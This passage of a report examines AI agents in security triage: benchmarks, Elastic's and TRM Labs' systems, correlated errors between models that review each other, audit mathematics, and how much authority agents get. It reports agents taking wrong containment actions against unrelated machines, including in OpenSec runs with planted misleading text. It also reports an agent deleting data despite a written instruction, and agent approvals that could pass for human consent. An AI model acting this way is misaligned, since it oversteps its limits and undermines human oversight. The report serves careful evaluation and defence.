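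AIDA's performance also depends heavily on the model. On the 300 alerts, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 with an F1 score of 0.952, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.098. Extra rounds helped one of the open models and hurt another. With GPT-4.1, the Judge never ordered a second round, so the main result doesn't show whether going back for more evidence helps.

The researchers ran AIDA, without the five competitors, on a second recording with a wider range of attacks. It caught 19 of 20 attacks among 337 alerts and raised two false alarms. For the attack it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once in a larger scan, so the search returned only the original alert. The Strategist, Adversary and Judge all worked from that result and reached the same conclusion.

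Both recordings come from the same family of datasets and contain security logs, not workplace records. The paper suggests that additional tools could supply account roles, approved maintenance and change records, but it doesn't test this. Such tools would also introduce outdated pages and misleading names, problems that logs mostly don't have.

### Elastic's bug-bounty reports

Elastic applied separate review to bug bounty reports, a task that involves more reading and less log searching. In a *bug bounty*, a company pays outside researchers to report security flaws. Elastic received over 1,390 such reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined, and blames language models for much of the increase.

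Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (August 2026) describes a system in which Claude first assesses each report in eight stages. It checks, for example, who could realistically carry out the attack and whether that person would gain any access they didn't already have. In the final stage, it reviews its own analysis within the same context. A separate reviewer then reads the original report and scores its severity before seeing the analysis. The reviewer can agree, correct details or disagree. If it disagrees, the automatic process stops and both views go to a security engineer. Otherwise, if the flaw seems worth testing, the system tries to reproduce it on a disposable machine.

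The order of reading is meant to prevent a problem seen in early versions of the system, which adopted the submitted report's wording without checking it in more than 30% of analyses. A researcher who calls a flaw critical can influence the reader, whether person or model. In Elastic's tests, the reviewer caught faults such as inflated severity scores and missed company rules in roughly 15% of cases.

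Elastic reports that the system agreed with human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports. That sounds reassuring, but agreement leaves several things open.

It is unclear how much of the system's agreement with people comes from easy rejections. The system rejects about 70% of reports at the analysis stage. If people had rejected a similar share of the 764 reports, a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them about 70% of the time.

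The 85% agreement figure also doesn't show whether the system tends to reject real flaws or accept bad reports. It leaves about 115 disagreements. Suppose people had accepted 230 of the reports. The system could have rejected 115 of those, half of all the real flaws, or it could have rejected none and accepted 115 bad reports. Agreement would be 85% either way. A 300-report sample gives some indication: after tuning, accuracy was 84% but precision was 68%. If precision has its usual meaning here, people had rejected about a third of the reports the system accepted. Elastic doesn't give the share of real flaws the system rejected.

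Elastic tuned its rules on its full history of more than 3,300 reports and doesn't say whether it kept the 764 separate. If it didn't, the 85% may overstate agreement on new reports. The company acknowledges that performance on new reports matters more but hasn't published it yet. It also doesn't report the agreement rate without the reviewer, so the reviewer's contribution is unknown. The human decisions may contain errors too, and a system could repeat those errors and still score perfectly.

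An engineer still decides every case, and Elastic concludes that "accuracy affects efficiency, not safety". This is true only if the engineer would notice a wrong recommendation. The reviewing model has to form its own opinion before it reads the analysis, which protects it from being led by someone else's conclusion. The engineer doesn't have this protection, because the finished analysis is attached to the report and the engineer can decide from that alone.

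### Errors that investigator and reviewer share

A reviewer helps only when it doesn't make the same mistake as the investigator. ALERT-BENCH allows a rough check of how often different approaches share mistakes. All five approaches missed 26 of the 225 attacks, compared with about nine if they had missed attacks independently at the rates in the table above. Some attacks are harder to find, and all five approaches ran on the same model. But at least one approach caught each of the other 199 attacks, so the way an agent searches also matters a good deal.

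A second model may repeat the first one's mistakes even if it comes from another company, because different models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that it weakens one model's supervision of another.

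Newer models don't escape this. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers, a task with known solutions. They were right about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. For two judges that are each wrong with probability *p*, the probability that both are wrong is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

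With each judge wrong in 8% of cases (*p*), independent judges would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors (ρ), both are wrong in about 4.8%. So when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, and a second opinion exposes roughly 40% of the first judge's errors, compared with 92% if the judges were independent.

Adding weaker open models made the group's errors less alike but didn't make the group more accurate. The mixed group's majority was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. Hossain and colleagues used general preference data, and the correlation could be higher or lower for chat messages and tickets. Changing the type of judge may not help much either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of model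 sold for such judgements.

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for software flaws in which some agents proposed possible flaws and others tried to disprove them. More than 80 agents made the same mistake of accepting a supposed weakness in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that would have let an attacker decrypt messages. They included all ten agents assigned specifically to review it. A fresh run then compiled the software, tested the claim and found that the weakness didn't exist.

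The reviewers also made the opposite mistake when they all rejected a possible flaw in lcms2, a library that handles colours in images. The finding was later revived and became CVE-2026-41254. Critics from a different model family removed about five false findings that earlier reviewers had passed, around 3% of all rejections. Agarwal developed the method during the campaign and reports on it alone, so these are observations and not a controlled comparison. Still, a new piece of evidence got the OpenSSL claim rejected after dozens of additional opinions had not.

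Much of triage can't be checked the way a program can, by compiling and running it. For example, no test can show whether a finance director accepted a risk. The closest check is to look in a source the investigator didn't use or to ask the person concerned. A second model that only rereads the five billing-export records does neither.

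## Measuring errors and deciding what an agent may do

Before a company lets an agent close alerts or change systems by itself, it needs to know how often the agent is wrong and how much harm each kind of error causes. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because an agent can be right about one part of a case and wrong about the rest.

### Four separate measures

| Measure | What a team counts |
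|---|---|
| Disposition | Attacks the agent dismissed and, separately, harmless alerts it escalated |
| Owner | Tickets in which the named person had the role that the decision required |
| Supported claims | Claims that the cited records fully support |
| Harm | Wrong actions that software carried out, and the damage from each |

Suppose billing-export-02 holds only synthetic test data behind a private network connection, like the bucket in Popper's 3 a.m. example. Closing the alert would then have been the right disposition, even though the agent named the wrong owner and cited an approval for another bucket. A test that scored only dispositions would give the agent full marks, and the agent could later use the same reasoning to close an alert on a bucket that holds customer invoices.

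Lucky results like this are common when most alerts are harmless. About 98% of Writer's alerts required no action, so an agent that closed every alert for an invented reason would still make the right decision about 98% of the time.

An agent can also miss attacks without changing its false-positive rate, because that rate is calculated only from harmless alerts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 alerts come from attacks, and two agents each escalate 70 of the 990 harmless ones. Both have a false-positive rate of about 7%, even if the first catches all ten attacks and the second dismisses nine of them. The fall in false positives that Anthropic reports for CLUE could have occurred whether CLUE caught every attack or dismissed most of them.

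### What security benchmarks measure

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) used SIABench to test dispositions directly. They gave four models 135 network alerts, each with a recording of the surrounding traffic, and asked whether each alert was real. The table adds up the results from two datasets.

| Model | Real attacks missed (of 55) | False alerts accepted as real (of 80) |
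|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 |

GPT-5 raised no false alerts but missed two more attacks than Claude. That difference is too small to rank the models, both of which date from 2025.

These miss rates are far lower than those in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, where every common agent design missed at least 40.4% of attacks, but the two tests used different models and tasks. SIABench supplies the relevant recording with each alert, while in the other test the agent has to decide what to search for.

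SIABench also contains 25 longer incidents with 229 questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, answering an average of 81.7% of the questions per incident correctly, but it got every question right in only eight incidents. One common cause of wrong answers was a failure at an earlier step. For example, a model that couldn't extract a malicious PDF from the traffic couldn't answer any of the questions about that PDF.

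*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can find a particular fact in a large set of logs. It uses 57 tables of Microsoft security logs, collected from eight simulated attacks on a fictional company. The agent starts from one alert and must write database queries to answer a question, such as which account an attacker used. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer that contains some of the intermediate steps earns part of a point.

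The best model in the 2026 edition, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606 on 589 test questions. But every question comes from a real attack chain, so the agent never has to decide whether an alert is harmless, and the score doesn't measure how often it would dismiss an attack.

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) scores the verdict and the evidence separately. The researchers, who work at Amazon Web Services, took 129 patterns from anonymised incident records and replayed variations of them in test cloud accounts. This gave them 475 attacks and 319 harmless cases. For each case, security engineers listed the findings a thorough investigation should produce, including facts not in the alert.

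The researchers' own agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. On the attack cases, however, it reported only 41.9% of the new findings that the engineers considered necessary. The true share may be higher, because a program matched findings by shared wording and could have missed paraphrases. An agent could also add invented findings to its report without lowering this score.

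None of these tests measures harm from an agent's actions. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulates an attacker who keeps advancing while an agent reads logs, alerts and emails. The agent can isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each.

| Model | Episodes with any action | Episodes with a wrong action | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence about the target |
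|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat. They also acted against unrelated machines, domains or accounts. An evaluation that measured only whether the agent recognised the attack would have missed these errors.

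Barnes describes Sonnet as better calibrated because it waited longer and made wrong moves in fewer episodes. Much of that advantage comes from acting less often. Sonnet took a wrong action in 72% of the episodes in which it acted, compared with 70% for DeepSeek, 77% for Gemini and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Every scenario in the simulation also includes planted text meant to mislead the agent, and the scoring doesn't penalise an agent for letting an attack continue.

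Workplace records are almost absent from all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Main score | Use of workplace messages |
|---|---|---|
| SIABench | Dispositions; answers about incidents | Phishing emails as samples to analyse |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Answers about attacks | Logs of who sent and received email |
| SIR-Bench | Dispositions; expected findings | None; the evidence is cloud logs and settings |
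| OpenSec | Actions | Simulated emails, some with planted instructions |

None of them tests an agent's ability to determine from colleagues' chat messages, tickets or meeting transcripts whether somebody approved an activity, and none scores whether the agent named the right owner. HERB and EnterpriseRAG-Bench contain such records but no security alerts. An agent could therefore do well on both kinds of test and still make the SEC-412 mistake.

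SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* similarly criticizes CyberSOCEval, a Meta benchmark that uses malware logs and threat reports, for lacking the mix of tickets, wikis, email threads and chat that analysts use every day. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security vendor, also reviewed ExCyTIn-Bench and two other tests, and found that none measured how long a team takes to detect or contain an attack.

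### Eight real tickets, each handled twice

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou tested an assistant at a university security centre, using real tickets instead of simulated attacks. Their small study, *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, is from a February 2026 workshop. Banstola is also the first author of the longer university study of analysts described earlier.

Two of the researchers had built the assistant and worked there as entry-level analysts. They divided eight tickets between them and handled each ticket once by hand and once with the assistant, alternating which method came first. The assistant ran on an open model inside the university's network. Like the agent in that study, it gathered evidence and drafted a report for the analyst to check.

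The paper reports a time saving of about 40%, but the times it lists for each ticket give 36% overall. The saving depends heavily on the order.

| Order | Average time by hand | Average time with the assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 15.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 56% |
| Assistant first (4 tickets) | 10.4 minutes | 10.0 minutes | 4% |
| All eight | 13.1 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 36% |

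An analyst who handles a ticket a second time already knows the answer, so the second attempt is faster whatever the method. A fairer comparison uses only first attempts, which averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the assistant, a saving of 37%. But the two groups contained different tickets, and with four in each, one difficult case can change the result. One ticket took 14.8 minutes with the assistant because the analyst had to decode part of the network traffic by hand.

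The study gives no accuracy rate but describes one error. An alert warned of a possible SQL injection using the REVERSE function. The assistant relied on the alert's wording and the outside address's bad reputation, called the traffic malicious, and recommended isolating the university's web server. The analyst told it to look at the traffic itself. The request was for an ordinary image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename, and the assistant changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

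If the assistant had been authorized to isolate machines, it could have taken a healthy web server offline before the analyst read the report. The time saved per ticket doesn't measure that risk. The researchers acknowledge that their test can show only that the approach is feasible, because it covered eight tickets handled by the people who built the tool.

### When dismissal is worth the risk

A team can calculate how sure it needs to be before it dismisses an alert without review. Suppose a review costs 50 dollars and, if the alert is a real attack, would prevent a loss of 500,000 dollars. These figures are invented. If *p* is the probability that the alert is an attack, dismissing it saves 50 dollars but costs *p* × 500,000 dollars on average. Dismissal is the cheaper choice only if:

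*p* × 500,000 < 50, which means *p* < 1/10,000

An agent that is 99% sure an alert is harmless falls far short of this threshold, even if its confidence score is accurate. A 1% chance of an attack is 100 times the allowed maximum, and skipping a 50-dollar review would carry an expected loss of 5,000 dollars.

The threshold depends on the possible loss and on how good the review is. If an attacker could cause a loss of at most 5,000 dollars, perhaps because the machine holds only test data, dismissal is justified when the probability of an attack is below 1 in 100. A reviewer who would recognise only half of the attacks prevents half as much loss on average, so the 1 in 10,000 threshold would rise to 1 in 5,000.

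### What an audit can prove

To check whether an agent meets the threshold, a team can draw a random sample of its dismissals and have people investigate them again. Suppose they recheck 300 and find no attacks. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest error rate still compatible with the audit, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

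(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A sample of 300 dismissals with no errors supports only the claim that fewer than about 1 in 100 are wrong. For any large sample of *n* dismissals with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 dismissals with no errors.

At 50 dollars per case, the smaller audit costs 15,000 dollars and the larger one 1.5 million, which is three times the loss that each review is supposed to prevent. One missed attack in the larger sample would raise the number of cases needed to about 47,000. If the auditors recognise only 80% of missed attacks, even an audit that finds none would need about 37,000 cases. The auditors also have to work without the agent's summary, or they may repeat its mistake. Agreement rates like Elastic's 85% are little help in measuring such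 rare errors.

The calculation still allows automatic dismissal for some alert types. If an alert type can cause a loss of at most 5,000 dollars, the threshold is 1 in 100, and 300 audits with no errors are just enough. But the team has to audit each type separately, because many harmless login alerts could hide a high error rate in a small group of public-bucket alerts.

A team can also learn more from fewer cases by planting simulated attacks, counting how many the agent misses, and combining that miss rate with an estimate of how common attacks are. The next table uses the rates from Begimher and colleagues, whose agent dismissed 2.9% of attacks and 73.4% of harmless alerts.

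| Attacks among incoming alerts | Attacks among dismissed alerts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 2,500 |
| 1 in 400 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 25,000 |

With those rates, the agent would meet the threshold only if fewer than about 1 in 400 incoming alerts came from attacks. This method needs far fewer reviews than a 30,000-case audit, but its two assumptions are less certain. The simulated attacks must be as hard to recognise as real ones, and the team must know how common attacks are, which it can only estimate from the attacks somebody has found. A random audit can still help check both assumptions.

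### How TRM Labs limits its agent

TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics company, has published one of the more detailed descriptions of what a security agent may do alone. In June 2026, it reported that its agent, based on Claude Opus, handles security alerts, reviews infrastructure changes, answers IT help requests and writes software patches, with authority that depends on the action.

| Action | What the agent may do |
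|---|---|
| Close an alert | Closes well-understood, low-risk alerts by itself; passes the rest to a person with the evidence it has gathered |
| Approve a change to infrastructure code | Approves a few low-risk types by itself; flags the rest for the security team |
| Patch vulnerable software | Writes the change; a person decides whether to merge it |
| Carry out an irreversible action | Posts a risk report and waits for a person to click Proceed or Cancel |
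| Change a runbook | Drafts the new text; a person reviews and merges it |

Over 30 days, the agent closed about 238 alerts by itself, or 17% of those it received, which implies a total of about 1,400. TRM also limits which tools the agent can use for each kind of work. The system has 56 tools, but the agent gets only about 25 when it handles alerts. TRM found that the model chose tools better from a smaller set.

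The agent may approve some types of changes alone, including pure formatting, extra read-only permissions outside the production systems, and switching on additional cloud services. It may also add a single line to the list of outside destinations that TRM's systems are allowed to contact. Although this change is short, it deserves caution because a new destination could give an attacker a way to send out stolen data. TRM doesn't explain what other checks apply to it.

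The agent approves changes through an ordinary user account, so its approval can satisfy a CODEOWNERS rule that lists that account. TRM copies every approval into Slack, where staff can see it. But someone who later reads only the code's history, or another agent searching for evidence of human consent, could mistake the agent's approval for a colleague's.

All of these figures are TRM's own. The company publishes the number of alerts closed and the average cost of handling an alert (29 cents). It doesn't publish how many closures were wrong, how many attacks the agent missed, how many of its approvals caused problems, or how often people click Cancel or reject a runbook.

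If TRM's staff had rechecked all 238 closures and found no errors, they could have claimed only that the error rate was below about 1.3%. Showing a much lower rate would take many more closures, and at the same pace the agent would need more than ten years to close 30,000 alerts. TRM may not need such strong evidence if the alerts the agent closes could never lead to large losses, but its account doesn't give enough detail to tell.

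### How far to widen an agent's authority

Some security practitioners argue that an agent should be given more authority as its record improves. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an opinion piece from the security vendor Exaforce, describes companies that at first let an agent only recommend actions. Once it has been reliable on a type of alert, they let it act alone within set limits. The piece argues that waiting is also risky, because alerts go uninvestigated while attackers use AI to move faster.

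The article's main example is Invisible Technologies, an Exaforce customer that reportedly cut its average investigation time by 95%. In one case, the system traced suspicious activity on a cloud account to a workspace shared by employees, and the team could quickly confirm this. The article gives no error rate, so it doesn't show whether the faster investigations were also more accurate.

SentinelLABS is more cautious, arguing that companies should treat models as assistants and not as autonomous analysts. It cites CyberSOCEval, in which models got most of the malware questions and about half of the threat-intelligence questions wrong. Those results come from older models, and newer ones would probably do better. On ExCyTIn-Bench, for example, the best score SentinelLABS cites is 0.368, compared with 0.606 in the later edition. Better scores still wouldn't measure how often an agent acts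 on a wrong owner or an invented approval.

In an interview with IT-Online, Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology firm Dariel, proposed basing an agent's authority on the consequences of its actions. An agent could gather evidence or isolate one laptop with little or no approval, because people can easily undo those actions. It would need permission for changes that are hard to reverse or affect many systems, and some actions would be forbidden. Slankamenac suggested that a company might accept a 1% or 2% error rate in the agent's immediate actions, with somebody reversing the mistakes by hand.

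Slankamenac points out that requiring a person to approve everything brings back the delay that automation was supposed to remove, and people who approve hundreds of recommendations may stop examining them. Both Slankamenac and the Exaforce piece would keep people in charge of the most consequential decisions, so much of the disagreement is about which decisions those are.

The hardest permission to decide is whether an agent may close alerts, because a closure is easy to reverse but a wrong one is hard to notice. A good track record is therefore weaker evidence for closing alerts than for isolating laptops. Users complain when their laptops are wrongly isolated, so after a few months the team has a fairly accurate count of those mistakes. About 150 isolations without an error would be enough to support an error rate below 2%. But a missed attack may never be recorded, so an agent that dismisses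 attacks can look more reliable every month.

The team therefore has good reason to use an agent's track record to give it more authority over actions whose mistakes quickly become visible. For dismissals, the team has to look for mistakes with random audits and planted attacks before it relies on the record. It should also test whether agents meet a 1% or 2% limit on wrong actions. The models that Barnes tested took about four wrong actions for every ten right ones, although in much more hostile conditions than those of an ordinary queue.

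A company shouldn't rely on the model to enforce the limits it chooses. Slankamenac recommends withholding permissions that the agent doesn't need and building approval into the workflow, so that a forbidden action fails even if the model attempts it. TRM's confirmation button works outside the model for the same reason. The written instruction at PocketOS failed because the agent's token still allowed deletions.

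Official guidance supports parts of this approach. Barnes notes that OWASP, which publishes software security advice, identifies an agent's access to tools as a key point of attack in its 2025 guide to agentic AI. That is a reason to treat the emails, tickets and web pages an agent reads as possible attempts to misuse its permissions. Slankamenac advises logging every tool call in enough detail to show what the agent did and why. For a dismissal, the log should include the version of each record the agent used.

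NIST advises continuing to check that patches remain in place, and the same practice would suit closed alerts. If somebody had approved public access to the billing-export-02 bucket until Friday, the agent could close the alert and schedule a check for Saturday morning.
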